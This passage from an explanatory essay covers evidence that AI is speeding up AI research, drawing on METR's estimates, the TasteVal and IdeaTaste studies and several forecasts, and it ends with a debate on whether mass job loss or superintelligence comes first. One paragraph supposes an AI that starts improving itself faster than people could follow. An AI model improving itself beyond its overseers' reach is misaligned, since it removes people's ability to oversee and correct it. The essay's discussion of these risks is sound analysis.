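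*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would have added about 0.7 and everything else about 0.2. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

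Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence was also ambiguous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

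By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that at the end of November the head of the laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to design, train and debug their successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. His account differs from the October report, but they could both be true if AI did a great deal of useful work while each further improvement became harder to find. The October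 report deserves more weight because it compared progress with an earlier trend, while his interview remark included no measurement. Anthropic may also be getting more help from AI than Google DeepMind is, which would also fit METR's lower figure for all developers combined.

### Choosing experiments and having new ideas

Writing code faster is of limited use if a company lacks the computing power to run its experiments. In an online debate in early 2025, one participant argued for this reason that AI could at most double the productivity of an AI company's researchers. His opponent gave a 20% chance that AI would multiply their productivity by ten before January 2027. METR measured how fast the models improved, not how productive each researcher was, so its report does not settle the bet. But a doubling of the overall pace suggests that the first participant's limit was too low or barely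 high enough.

The shortage of computation matters less if AI gets better at choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested this skill on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while a second AI agent, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each run could use one processor for up to 40 hours. At least two human experts attempted each problem with the same coding agent and the same limits, and the best human attempt served as the standard. For a given score,

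compute multiplier = processor hours the expert needed / processor hours the model needed

If an expert reaches a score in 40 hours and a model reaches it in 20, the multiplier is 2, which is as useful as a processor that runs twice as fast. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

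The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months throughout. Models now match an expert's best result much sooner, but the multiplier doesn't count any improvement beyond that result. If both trends continued for another year, the models would become 16 times as efficient, but their final scores would not quite double.

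These problems are easier to work on than most frontier research because each has a quick and reliable measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid that measure in four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point, whereas the strongest experts first measured how much results varied between starting points and ignored any gain smaller than that.

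The kind of ideas the models had matters more for the second phase. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the models' final submissions. Some tuned a known recipe, many combined published techniques, and a few changed the structure of one. None contained a component that was new to the research literature, and neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs.

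This is weak evidence for Kanan's claim about recombination, because the human experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 72% combined published techniques, 20% tuned a known recipe and 8% modified a technique. A problem that someone can solve with a few days on one processor may not require invention. The study shows that AI can speed up the search through known techniques. That would make online learning arrive sooner if some combination of adapters, replay and fine-tuning is enough, but it may do little to produce the new learning algorithm that Byrnes expects.

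TasteVal also doesn't test how well models choose problems, because the researchers supplied them. Two other tests suggest that models are weaker at this. In one, which Anthropic reported in August 2026, a model reads 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and picks the one in each pair that it thinks experienced researchers prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and another human researcher would agree about 77% of the time.

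In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature as of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals from them, and compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models did about as well as people at predicting broad research directions but much worse at predicting concrete approaches. Both tests reward agreement with human researchers, so a brilliant but unpopular idea would score badly. The tests are better evidence about ordinary research judgement than about the ability to start a new paradigm.

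Even so, the effect on forecasts could be large. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a mathematical model of how AI might automate AI research. Its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the probability that improving research judgement alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, because it assumes the trend on eight small problems also holds for the far larger experiments at frontier companies.

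### Why companies may not switch

Faster research may prolong the first phase instead of starting the second. Astral Codex Ten argues that frontier companies won't risk a new paradigm while scaling works. This partly weakens the same essay's Lindy's law calculation, which estimates when an idea will be discovered. Years could then pass before anyone builds a large system with it.

Alexander does not think this would slow AI down. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try the proposals they already have, after which progress would continue from where it left off. On this view, the best way to forecast AI's abilities is to extend the present trend, whatever method produces it. The forecast assumes that one of those proposals works at scale, which nobody has yet shown.

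Companies such as AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab have no language-model business to protect, so they can make the switch now, but they have far less computing power than the largest companies. That would be a serious handicap if the second phase requires simulating a million lives, as the outer loop proposed by Dupoux and colleagues might. If Byrnes is right that one gaming graphics card is enough, having less computing power would hardly matter, and the largest companies' preferences would not delay the second phase.

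AI companies could also choose to slow down. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Amodei published an essay on 12 September urging the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. At the time, METR was measuring the acceleration of AI development at Anthropic, his company. A general slowdown would delay the second phase only if it also covered the smaller companies trying to build that phase's agents.

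### Whether mass job loss would come first

Byrnes and Liron both expect a far more powerful kind of AI to follow today's, but they disagree about whether most people will lose their jobs before it arrives. Byrnes told Liron that he expected "catastrophe or utopia sooner than job loss". He suggested that asking how superintelligence will affect employment is like asking how the moon crashing into the Earth would affect US-China trade. When pressed for a number, he put the chance of catastrophe at about 90%.

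Liron expects a wave of unemployment first. Agents already do much of his work as a programmer, and he thinks they will next take assignments straight from the boss, so that nobody has to manage them, and then replace the boss. Production would be high and life would go on despite the unemployment. A couple of years later, an AI would work out what the brain does that current systems don't, and use that to start improving itself faster than people could follow.

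Byrnes and Liron disagree first about how much work requires new concepts. Byrnes thinks even routine jobs do, so a system that could replace most workers would need real continual learning. It would then already belong to the second phase, and ordinary unemployment would not last long enough to matter. Liron thinks nearly all jobs, including his own, consist of tasks that a model with fixed weights can already do or will soon be able to do.

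The order also depends on how quickly firms replace people and how quickly the second phase unfolds. Suppose that language models become able to do half of all office jobs in 2029, and that someone discovers the new learning algorithm in 2032. If firms take two years to reorganise, mass job loss comes first, in 2031, as Liron expects. If they take five, it comes in 2034, and the zero to 30 person-years of further research that Byrnes expects to be needed could have produced superintelligence by then. Liron and Byrnes could therefore agree about what language models can do and still disagree about which comes first.

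Byrnes is less sure of his view than the remark about the moon suggests. When Liron asked whether unemployment above 10% or 20% would mean that the second phase had begun, he declined to commit to a number. He said that some jobs involve little concept-building and might be automated earlier. He also said he did not know whether the remaining weaknesses of language models would soon disappear or reflected a lasting limit. If unemployment stayed above 20% for several years while models still had fixed weights, that would be strong evidence against his view. Liron's view would be less plausible if a continual learner outperformed people at research while most offices were still fully staffed.

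The two accounts can also be combined. Greenblatt expects AI to automate AI research completely before any system learns from experience as efficiently as the best people do. AI researchers would then be among the first workers fully replaced by language models, and the models' discoveries could start the second phase before most other employers had reorganised. The new paradigm would come out of the first phase, as Liron expects, but before mass unemployment, as Byrnes expects.
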